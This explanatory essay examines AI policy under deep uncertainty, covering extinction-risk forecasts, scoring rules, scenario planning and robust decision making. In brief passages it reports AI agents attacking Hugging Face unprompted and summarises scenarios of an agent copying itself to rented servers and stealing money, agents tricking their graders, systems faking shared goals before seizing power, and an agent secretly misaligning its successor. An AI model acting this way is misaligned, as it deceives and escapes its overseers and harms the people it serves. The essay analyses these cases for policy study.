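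Irving agrees that the outcome depends on what people do, so an estimate like his 50% is incomplete until he specifies the policy it assumes. They differ on how much care can achieve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that care will be enough for future ones. On China, Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

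The precautions so far are small. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If that is accurate, the delay was useful, whatever one thinks of the larger argument.

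### Drexler's case for cooperation

The engineer Eric Drexler starts from the same uncertainty about who is ahead and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that no state can be justifiably confident of winning. Counting chips doesn't reveal who leads, because new algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. States also don't know what their rivals have discovered or stolen. In 2023, for example, American officials learned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. And a technical lead may not become a military one, because weapons often perform unpredictably in real wars.

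Drexler thinks the situation would be even more dangerous if the uncertainty went away. A nuclear power that became convinced it was losing might act before the winner's advantage was complete. One option he mentions is a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centers, for hundreds of kilometers around without directly hurting anyone on the ground. Bauschard similarly argues that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act against Taiwan.

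Drexler recommends a modest approach in which states can keep their competitive positions while they work together on safety standards, defensive technology and verification methods, then cooperate more if the risks become clearer. He is more confident about the long run than about next year, because he expects advanced AI eventually to produce enormous wealth, which would leave states less to gain by fighting over shares of it.

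However, a state that can't tell how advanced its rival is will also struggle to tell whether its rival is keeping an agreement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this to the 1963 test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. From outside, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Drexler expects AI itself to make verification much easier, through software that people can prove secure. That may happen, but it is a forecast about AI, whose near future he describes as unpredictable. Uncertainty makes racing less attractive because a state may lose, but it also makes cooperation less attractive because the rival may cheat. Which effect is stronger depends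 on how good verification is and how harmful each side thinks defeat would be. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study this kind of question.

### The symmetry objection

Restricting AI also has unknown results, some of which could be catastrophic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to the strong precautionary principle long before the current debate. He argued that nearly every course of action, including regulation and doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a rule that forbids risky actions forbids nearly all of them. In his view, people who find the principle helpful are usually considering only one of the risks.

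A restriction on AI might delay medical treatments (Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later). It might hold back careful developers whose systems would have helped to stop an engineered epidemic, or give a dictatorship time to catch up. A law might also miss its target, as Hanson worried early rules would. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company had the same worry in 2023 and 2024, and so supported transparency rules. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough that the government should have the power to block the release of a dangerous model.

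The objection suggests a way to test any argument that moves from uncertainty to a policy, which is to replace the feared outcome with its opposite and change as little else as possible. If the argument still works, uncertainty is not what supports the conclusion.

| Argument | The same argument reversed |
|---|---|
| Tokson: AI may be catastrophic and nobody can quantify the risk, so restrict it. | Restriction may be catastrophic and nobody can quantify the risk, so leave AI alone. |
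| Irving: nobody will know in time whether superintelligence kills us, so pause. | Nobody will know in time whether a pause hands the world to a dictatorship, so carry on. |
| Convexity: harm may accelerate, so uncertainty favors caution. | Benefits may accelerate, so uncertainty favors speed. |
| The race: China may be closer than we think, so don't slow down. | Loss of control may be closer than we think, so slow down. |
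| Drexler: nobody can be confident of winning, so cooperate. | Nobody can be confident that the other side will comply, so compete. |

Every argument in the table can be reversed to support the opposite conclusion. The original conclusions may still be right, but their supporters need other grounds for them. Tokson can point to the survey, in which large numbers of AI researchers give extinction from AI a substantial probability. No comparable group thinks that safety testing might kill everyone. A reversed argument matters only if its premise is about as credible as the original's. In Tokson's case it is less credible, at least for light regulation, but the two premises are much closer in credibility for a ban that one country adopts alone.

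Irving could appeal to irreversibility, since a government can lift a pause but nobody can undo extinction. This argument is weaker against the worst outcomes a pause might cause, because a dictatorship with a permanent military advantage might also be impossible to undo. He would then have to argue that such a dictatorship is less likely than extinction, or less bad, and many people would agree with him on both points.

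The weak precautionary principle passes the test. "Uncertainty is no excuse for refusing to protect people" and "uncertainty is no excuse for refusing to go ahead" can both be true, because neither requires a particular action.

Some arguments for restricting AI can't be turned into arguments for speeding it up. Amodei argued in September that agents had already attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do, and that more capable agents with the same dispositions would do more damage. To reverse this argument, someone would have to claim that more capable agents with those dispositions would do more good, and the attack is no reason to believe that. Amodei's argument relies on evidence about how the agents behaved, so his critics have to dispute the evidence or what he infers from it. Breakthrough Journal does this by tracing the attack to badly designed training and a poorly secured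 test, which companies could fix without slowing down.

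## Whether probabilities of catastrophe should guide policy

Many people who want to restrict AI support their case with a probability of catastrophe, such as Hinton's 10–20% or Irving's 50%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should ignore all such estimates.

They start from the premise that a state owes people an explanation when it restricts them. In their view, it should not limit anyone's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to the public, especially if the policy imposes heavy and uneven burdens. Their example is a limit on open models, which would require the companies that benefit from those models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative future risk.

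Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to use past frequencies. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it counts, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

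A good theory can make up for a lack of data on how often an event happens, as it does for asteroid impacts. Astronomers can extrapolate from small impacts to huge ones that nobody has recorded, and data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. For AI, some forecasters assume that a system as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control of such a system.

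That leaves judgment, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters who can't explain their intuitions can still ask to be trusted because their earlier forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no track record could show skill at this kind of question. They also suspect the published numbers are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

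The premise about government is the easiest part to attack. Tokson replied that it "would invalidate a massive swath of current laws and regulations", and he is probably right, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many drug laws and zoning rules. A weaker version, that more intrusive laws need stronger justification, is more plausible, but it would allow testing and reporting rules on fairly thin evidence. Letting development continue also exposes people to a risk that many reasonably object to, so the premise does not clearly favor leaving AI unregulated.

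### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute opened its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a careful attempt to estimate the probability of these risks. Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward people once the answers are known, which works badly for existential risks. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators are hard to find.

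As Rose Hadshar describes the design in a summary written with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks worked through four stages until October, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. For dates after 2030, the organizers used "reciprocal scoring": participants also predicted what the other participants would forecast, and those who came closest scored best. The medians for AI were:

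| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Different views about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. When a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% and the experts' was 6%.

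According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They support this with their finding that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Participants who commented on the announcement gave more practical explanations. They had exchanged written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous people, and replies often took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

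The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares superforecasters and experts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who insisted on using the extinction forecasts to prefer the superforecasters'. The AI results weaken that advice, but they cover only four questions. The comparison gave no other reason to prefer either group's forecasts, because short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

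### Later surveys and what they count as a catastrophe

Surveys reach more people than tournaments but get less thought from each. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% on three of four differently worded questions about extinction or a similar outcome, and 10% on the fourth. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, who was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the danger for granted.

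The format of a question can affect the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee expected a much smaller effect on experts, who had thought about the subject before, but the institute had not yet tested that.

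*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried. The paper attributes their calm to a lack of knowledge. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read safety research.

The newest results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts. Narayanan co-authored the panel's founding report, which fits his view that forecasts of AI milestones are useful even though forecasts of extinction aren't. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's May and June 2026 estimates of the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid, the median is 10% by 2100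 and 1% by 2030.

Another study from the same summer has results that seem far more alarming, but it set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the panel did. Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The panel's threshold is roughly 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On current trends, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical countermeasures, 5 of the 24 stayed above 10%, according to the University of Queensland (2026). The panel also considered a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and its median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050. A politician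 who quotes "a 10% chance of catastrophe" could be citing either study.

### Whether anyone could detect an exaggerated risk

If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at one in a million, expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people are 80 million by the first estimate and 8,000 by the second, so it matters who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we could not tell even from perfect records of the forecasters' other predictions, because the standard scores barely penalize someone who exaggerates small risks.

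The two most common scores are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability q, the logarithmic score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so a perfect score is zero and worse scores are more negative. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Both are "proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% misses a perfect score by only about 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score.

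Now imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below a floor, written ε, of 1%. F is better, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take to see that:

1. F and G differ only when the true probability is below ε, which is a fraction ε of the questions.
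2. On those questions, F's expected advantage is roughly ε on the logarithmic score and ε² on the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all questions, the advantage is therefore roughly ε² or ε³.
4. Luck also affects the scores. Its effect on an average of N forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.
5. F's advantage becomes visible once 1/√N is smaller than ε² or ε³, which means that N must exceed about 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶.

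With ε = 1/100, this gives 100⁴ (a hundred million) forecasts on the logarithmic score and 100⁶ (a trillion) on the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

The arithmetic is right up to constant factors, but the task is much harder than it has to be because F and G answer different questions. Most of the luck in step 4 comes from one of them getting easier questions or more favorable outcomes. *Who has the best probabilities* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in prediction tournaments, warns that there is no fair way to compare scores on different sets of events. If F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, so the luck on those questions cancels out. The number of forecasts needed then grows only as 1/ε², and about 100,000 are enough on either score.

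Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that (0.99³⁰⁰). But nobody has 300 settled questions that resemble extinction by AI, and a forecaster could be excellent on earthquakes and still be wrong about superintelligence. The real obstacle to checking such forecasts is therefore the missing reference class, and the proof adds less to the argument than its huge numbers make it seem.

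A different scoring rule wouldn't help much. *Who has the best probabilities* describes a rule designed for rare events such as earthquakes, but for small probabilities it gives almost the same results as the logarithmic score. Statisticians have proved a stronger limit for forecasts of quantities, such as rainfall or a disaster's death toll. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) explains that no proper score can reliably distinguish a forecast that gives extreme values the right probabilities from one that doesn't.

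Forecasters face a much harsher penalty for going too low than for going too high. Anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Unsure forecasters do best by reporting the mean of their range, as a footnote to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% equally likely to be right should report about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the effect when they infer that unsure forecasters will rationally report the high end of their range.

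### What the numbers can still do

Molly Hickman, who analyzed the tournament's data for the Forecasting Research Institute, published a reply defending the use of probabilities in policy. One of her reasons is that words are less clear than numbers. People differ widely on what "very unlikely" means, and a policymaker who hears that a risk is "negligible" can't tell whether that means 1% or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that numbers are misleading too, because few people can reason well with very small ones. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

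Hickman also values how forecasts change over time. Two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, one news outlet announced that Russia would not invade. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the probability of an invasion rose from 34% in December to 45% in late January, then jumped to 70% about two weeks before the attack. Forecasts can also show in advance which events would change a person's mind. For AI, Hickman imagines a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. Someone who had put the probability of extinction at one in a million and of the attack at 1% could consistently raise their extinction estimate up to a hundredfold after such an attack. Someone who had put them at 10% and 80% could raise it no higher than 12.5%.

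Her last reason is accountability. She suggests trusting people less about AI if its progress keeps surprising them. That is sensible for forecasts of capabilities. The tournament's first 38 answers don't support doing the same for extinction risk, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about the long run. The questions due in 2030 will be a better test.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because these are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Unreliable estimates can't show whether restrictions are needed, so the case against restrictions has to rest on Narayanan and Kapoor's other arguments, such as their claim that society adopts technology slowly.

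Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability doesn't show. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and engineers were certain to deflect it, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but canceling the mission because of that low probability would let the asteroid hit. The problem is worse with AI, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of business, so it isn't clear what "no precautions" would mean. The 2026 panel's comparison of slow and rapid progress helps, but a legislature would also want to know the risk with and without a particular law.

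For some decisions the dispute over numbers matters less than it seems. Hadshar reports how the tournament's participants would have divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though one group's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the other's. But they were choosing where to add a little effort, and their agreement doesn't carry over to a much bigger step such as a ban on training larger models.

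### Multiplying uncertain steps

Tokson dealt with the missing reference class by splitting the catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each from precedents, and multiplying the estimates. In the best-known calculation of this kind, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used six steps in 2021 to estimate about a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. The estimate for each step is uncertain, and multiplying them widens the range of plausible results more than most people expect.

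Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and for each step we think it equally likely that the true chance is 0.1 or 0.9. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a chance of 0.9 | Combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean product is 12.5%, the same as the chance of three coin flips all landing heads, but half of the combinations give a product below 1%. A low probability at any one step makes the product low, and high probabilities at other steps can't offset it because no probability exceeds 1.

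*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a philanthropic fund, applies this to Carlsmith's six steps. The author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, far below the respondents' average of 23% when they estimated the overall risk directly.

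The results do vary widely, but the headline figure depends on which average the author chose. The 1.6% is a geometric mean (of the odds), which multiplies the results together and takes a root, so very low values have a lot of influence. The ordinary mean of the same results is just under 10%. In 8,000 hypothetical worlds, with 1,000 for each of the eight combinations above, catastrophe would strike 729 + 3 × 81 + 3 × 9 + 1 = 1,000, or 12.5%. The geometric mean of the eight chances is 2.7%, which would imply only 216 catastrophes. A policymaker who must decide now, without knowing which kind of world this is, should therefore use the ordinary mean.

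The essay borrows its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. The spread of results matters more in that paper because the question is how likely it is that there are no other civilizations, and the mean number of civilizations doesn't answer it. If a coin flip decided whether the galaxy had ten billion civilizations besides ours or none, the mean would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance that we are alone. In the AI case, each result is already a probability of catastrophe, so the overall probability is the mean of the results.

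The median, or middle value, is useful for other purposes. It protects a survey against careless answers, because one person who writes 99% can raise the mean of ten answers by up to ten percentage points and hardly move the median. However, it also ignores how high the most worried experts' estimates are. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was 3%, while the quartiles imply a mean of at least 3.8%. A government that trusted all of those experts equally should use the mean. The median, or better the whole spread of estimates, also matters if someone can find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world before committing to a policy. The essay's most useful suggestion is to prepare a strategy for each world and spend more on finding out which we are in, for example by studying whether people could contain a system that tried to take over.

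The author admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are related, and they probably are. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may well think it will be hard to contain, for the same reasons. The method removes any such connection by mixing answers from different respondents. If the three steps in the example are either all high or all low, the chance of catastrophe is either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the mean rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. The model also assumes that catastrophe requires every step to go wrong. If any one of three failures were enough, the same inputs would give a mean of 87.5%, and half of the combinations would be above 99%.

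### Broad timelines

The range of dates when AI might transform the world matters to every planner, because different dates call for different preparations. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that because experts continue to disagree, everyone else should hold a wide distribution over dates. An outsider who adopts one camp's narrow range assumes that equally informed people in the other camp are very unlikely to be right.

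Many of the experts have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, has a reputation for expecting AI very soon. He considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all mental work, but he gives only a 27% chance that this happens by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than about 25 years. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong is 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

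Ord warns policymakers against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear, which he thinks is unlikely before the events begin.

Ord recommends plans that cover the whole range of possible arrival dates for transformative AI. Governments should prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they would be least ready. But some people should found research fields, train students and write books, even though this work takes years to have an effect. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.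 Plans for later dates should depend less on today's leading companies and politicians. By 2035, he notes, export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own.

Ord's argument for a wide distribution is convincing for people with no special insight into the subject, but it doesn't determine the distribution's shape. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's median would cut the value of the same book by at least half. The two could agree that a society needs both emergency plans and slow projects but disagree about how to divide money between them.

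## Choosing policies that hold up across many futures

Ord recommends planning for the whole range of dates on which AI might transform the world. This is difficult because a policy that suits an early transformation may be wasteful or harmful if the transformation comes late. One approach is to describe several futures, work out how each policy would do in each, and look for a policy that does acceptably in most. Analysts call such a policy robust. It may not be the best policy for any single future, but people can support it without agreeing on which future is coming.

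*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends using AI forecasts in this way. It notes that defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without waiting to agree on how likely one is. It calls on governments to plan for AI scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal, and have had too little preparation. It also warns against planning around comfortable futures, since preparing for a hard scenario often produces tools that work in easier ones. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a summary of a workshop at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, similarly urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures. But analysts rarely cover the whole range themselves. The RAND report, for example, mostly assumes that AI will keep improving, and doesn't develop a scenario in which AI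 stagnates.

### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios that policymakers can use to test their plans. CFG's *The future of AI* organizes them around two variables. One is whether AI systems automate AI research and so improve rapidly, or progress levels off and leaves more specialized tools. The other is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several actors compete. Each scenario has two possible endings:

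| Scenario | Main story | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Developers run short of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investment dries up. | *A bright winter*: AI becomes an ordinary, widely available tool. *Decentralised mayhem*: a research group removes the safeguards from a capable open model, and automated hacking spreads. |
| Big AI | Five American companies sell agents that work well under human supervision, and people come to depend on them. | *The agent economy*: European open models offer an alternative. *Silicon blackmail*: the companies threaten to leave Europe while lobbying it to weaken its laws. |
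| Diplomacy | An agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft, before its developer shuts it down. Governments begin to cooperate. | *Licensed utopia*: under a treaty, a few licensed companies build very advanced AI safely. *Unstable pause*: safety research falls behind, and the United States and China start using more powerful systems anyway. |
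| Arms race | The United States and China run secret state projects, and neither can check what the other is doing. | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan, and automated weapons speed up the fighting. *Multipolar world*: a nuclear standoff ends in a truce, which outside inspectors monitor. |
| Take-off | AI systems take over AI research and later run whole organizations. | *The cognitive revolution*: people enjoy abundance but are no longer really in control. *Loss of control*: most of the systems had only pretended to share human goals, and they seize power in 2032. |

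To build the scenarios, CFG listed 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, then kept nine that were fairly independent of one another. The nine include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone has a reliable method of alignment, and whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into ten story outlines. It then revised the stories with the help of 20 experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry. The team decided not to say how likely each scenario was, because it wanted readers to take all of them seriously.

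The choice of which combinations to discard has a large effect, because policies are tested only against the futures that remain. CFG left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. It explained that this future isn't unlikely, but that futures with misuse are more relevant to policy. A ban on open models will therefore tend to look better in these scenarios than it should. *The agent economy*, where open agents do little harm, only partly offsets this.

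The scenarios can still help identify a policy's side effects. In *Decentralised mayhem*, governments ban the release of the most capable open models only after the wave of hacking, and an earlier ban might well have prevented it. In *Silicon blackmail*, the United States restricts open models early, so Europeans have few alternatives when the American companies threaten to leave. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes the same conflict in general terms. Measures that tighten control over AI protect against misuse but can concentrate power, while distributing AI widely protects against concentrated power but can make misuse easier.

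Some measures avoid this conflict. Barak recommends early detection of viruses and faster vaccines as protection against engineered diseases, and both would also help in a natural pandemic. They would be valuable in *Take-off*, where terrorists release a virus made with the help of an open model, and would still be of some use if AI stopped improving. They would do nothing about the companies in *Silicon blackmail*, so a government would need other policies for that scenario.

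Some of the scenarios' dates have already passed. In *Plateau*, progress has flattened by late 2026, which did not happen, though a plateau could still come later. Nova's escape, set in late 2027, somewhat resembles the real attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. CFG didn't offer the scenarios as predictions, but planners still need to keep replacing futures that can no longer occur.

### One detailed story

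*AI 2027* follows a single line of events in detail and branches only near the end. In Barak's summary, a company builds a series of AI agents, each of which helps build and align the next, until a badly misaligned Agent 4 secretly makes sure Agent 5 is even more misaligned. Barak finds this scenario much more realistic than the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability. But he now thinks it is less likely than it once seemed, and he expects warning signs if events start to go that way.

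A writer who has to say who does what each month will notice gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. When CFG chose which factors to track, it drew on an earlier story of this kind, written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

But each added detail makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, which can't be right, because a break after an invasion is only one way a break could happen. The invasion made the break seem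 more likely by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

Readers of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake. Its story depends on AI matching top experts by 2028, which Kokotajlo himself gives only a 27% chance. It also depends on many other events going a particular way, so the full story must be less likely than that.

Offering several scenarios makes it harder to mistake one for a forecast, but readers may then assume all five are equally likely or choose the middle one. Ten endings are also few compared with the 512 combinations CFG began with, and computers can test a policy against far more.

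### Robust decision making

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method of testing policies by simulation. It grew out of an argument there about computer models of war. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, skeptics challenged RAND's modelers to predict the battle before the British fleet arrived. The modelers declined, saying that their models provided insight, not predictions, and the skeptics asked what such insight was worth. Robust decision making is based on the answer that a model too crude to predict a war may still help a commander decide which ships to bring, by showing the conditions under which each choice would go wrong.

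The steps are easiest to follow with an example. Imagine that a government is considering a law that requires outside audits of advanced AI models:

1. Analysts and the people affected list the goals, levers, unknowns and models. The goals might be few serious incidents and continued economic growth. Levers are things the government controls, such as how many auditors it trains. The unknowns might include how fast AI improves and how often an audit misses a dangerous system. The models describe how all of these affect one another.
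2. A computer generates thousands of combinations of values for the unknowns. Each combination is one possible future, and the computer calculates how well the law would meet the goals in it.
3. The analysts look for what the failures have in common. They might find that the law fails mostly when developers release new systems faster than auditors can examine them.
4. They revise the law, perhaps by requiring continuous audits once progress passes a certain speed, and run the simulations again. The new version may fail under other conditions, so they repeat the process until the government can live with the failures that remain.

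In this method, people who expect different futures can test the same proposal and may find that they agree on it anyway. Conventional analysis instead seeks agreement on what will happen before calculating the best policy. Lempert wants the public and policymakers to work with experts throughout, using several models instead of one.

Finding what the failures have in common is hard when there are dozens of unknowns. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes the two standard tools. One, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box that contains all the simulated futures. It repeatedly trims a thin slice off one edge so that failures make up a growing share of what remains. The final box can be described in a short phrase, such as "fast progress and few auditors". The other tool, a classification tree, splits the futures into groups and is often more accurate, but analysts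 have generally found the boxes more useful for policy.

Analysts judge a box by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, the share of futures inside it that are failures. Suppose a law fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. A box that contains 150 futures, of which 120 are failures, has a coverage of 60% and a density of 80%. It would give the government a good idea of when the law is likely to fail, but it would miss 40% of the failures.

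### A completed case from climate policy

In 2000, Robalino and Lempert published one of the first complete analyses of this kind, on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Economists generally recommend a tax on carbon. Robalino and Lempert wanted to know whether governments should also subsidize clean technology, so they compared four strategies: a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. The tax would rise each year but fall back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy would end once the technology had clearly succeeded or failed.

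Their model simulated producers who choose among energy technologies and learn from one another how well each one works. It had 30 uncertain inputs, including how quickly clean technology would get cheaper and how much damage climate change would do. A computer searched for combinations of inputs that were as different as possible but still reproduced the world's economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and it found 1,611. Emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century were about ten times as high in some of the resulting futures as in others.

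The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two strategies. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and there were few barriers to new technology, but the combination was nearly as good in those cases. Elsewhere the combination did better, often by a lot, so Robalino and Lempert judged it the more robust choice. Their detailed comparison covered only a few of the 30 inputs, so they had a computer search the others for futures that would contradict their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

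Other planners have since used the method on ongoing disputes. The US Bureau of Reclamation and the states that share the Colorado River used it to agree on where their water supply was vulnerable. It is less clear how much the method improves the results of decisions, because researchers have done few evaluations.

### Proposals for AI policy

No one appears to have published a complete robust decision making analysis of an AI policy. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using this family of methods for AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and says its main value is in revealing unintended consequences.

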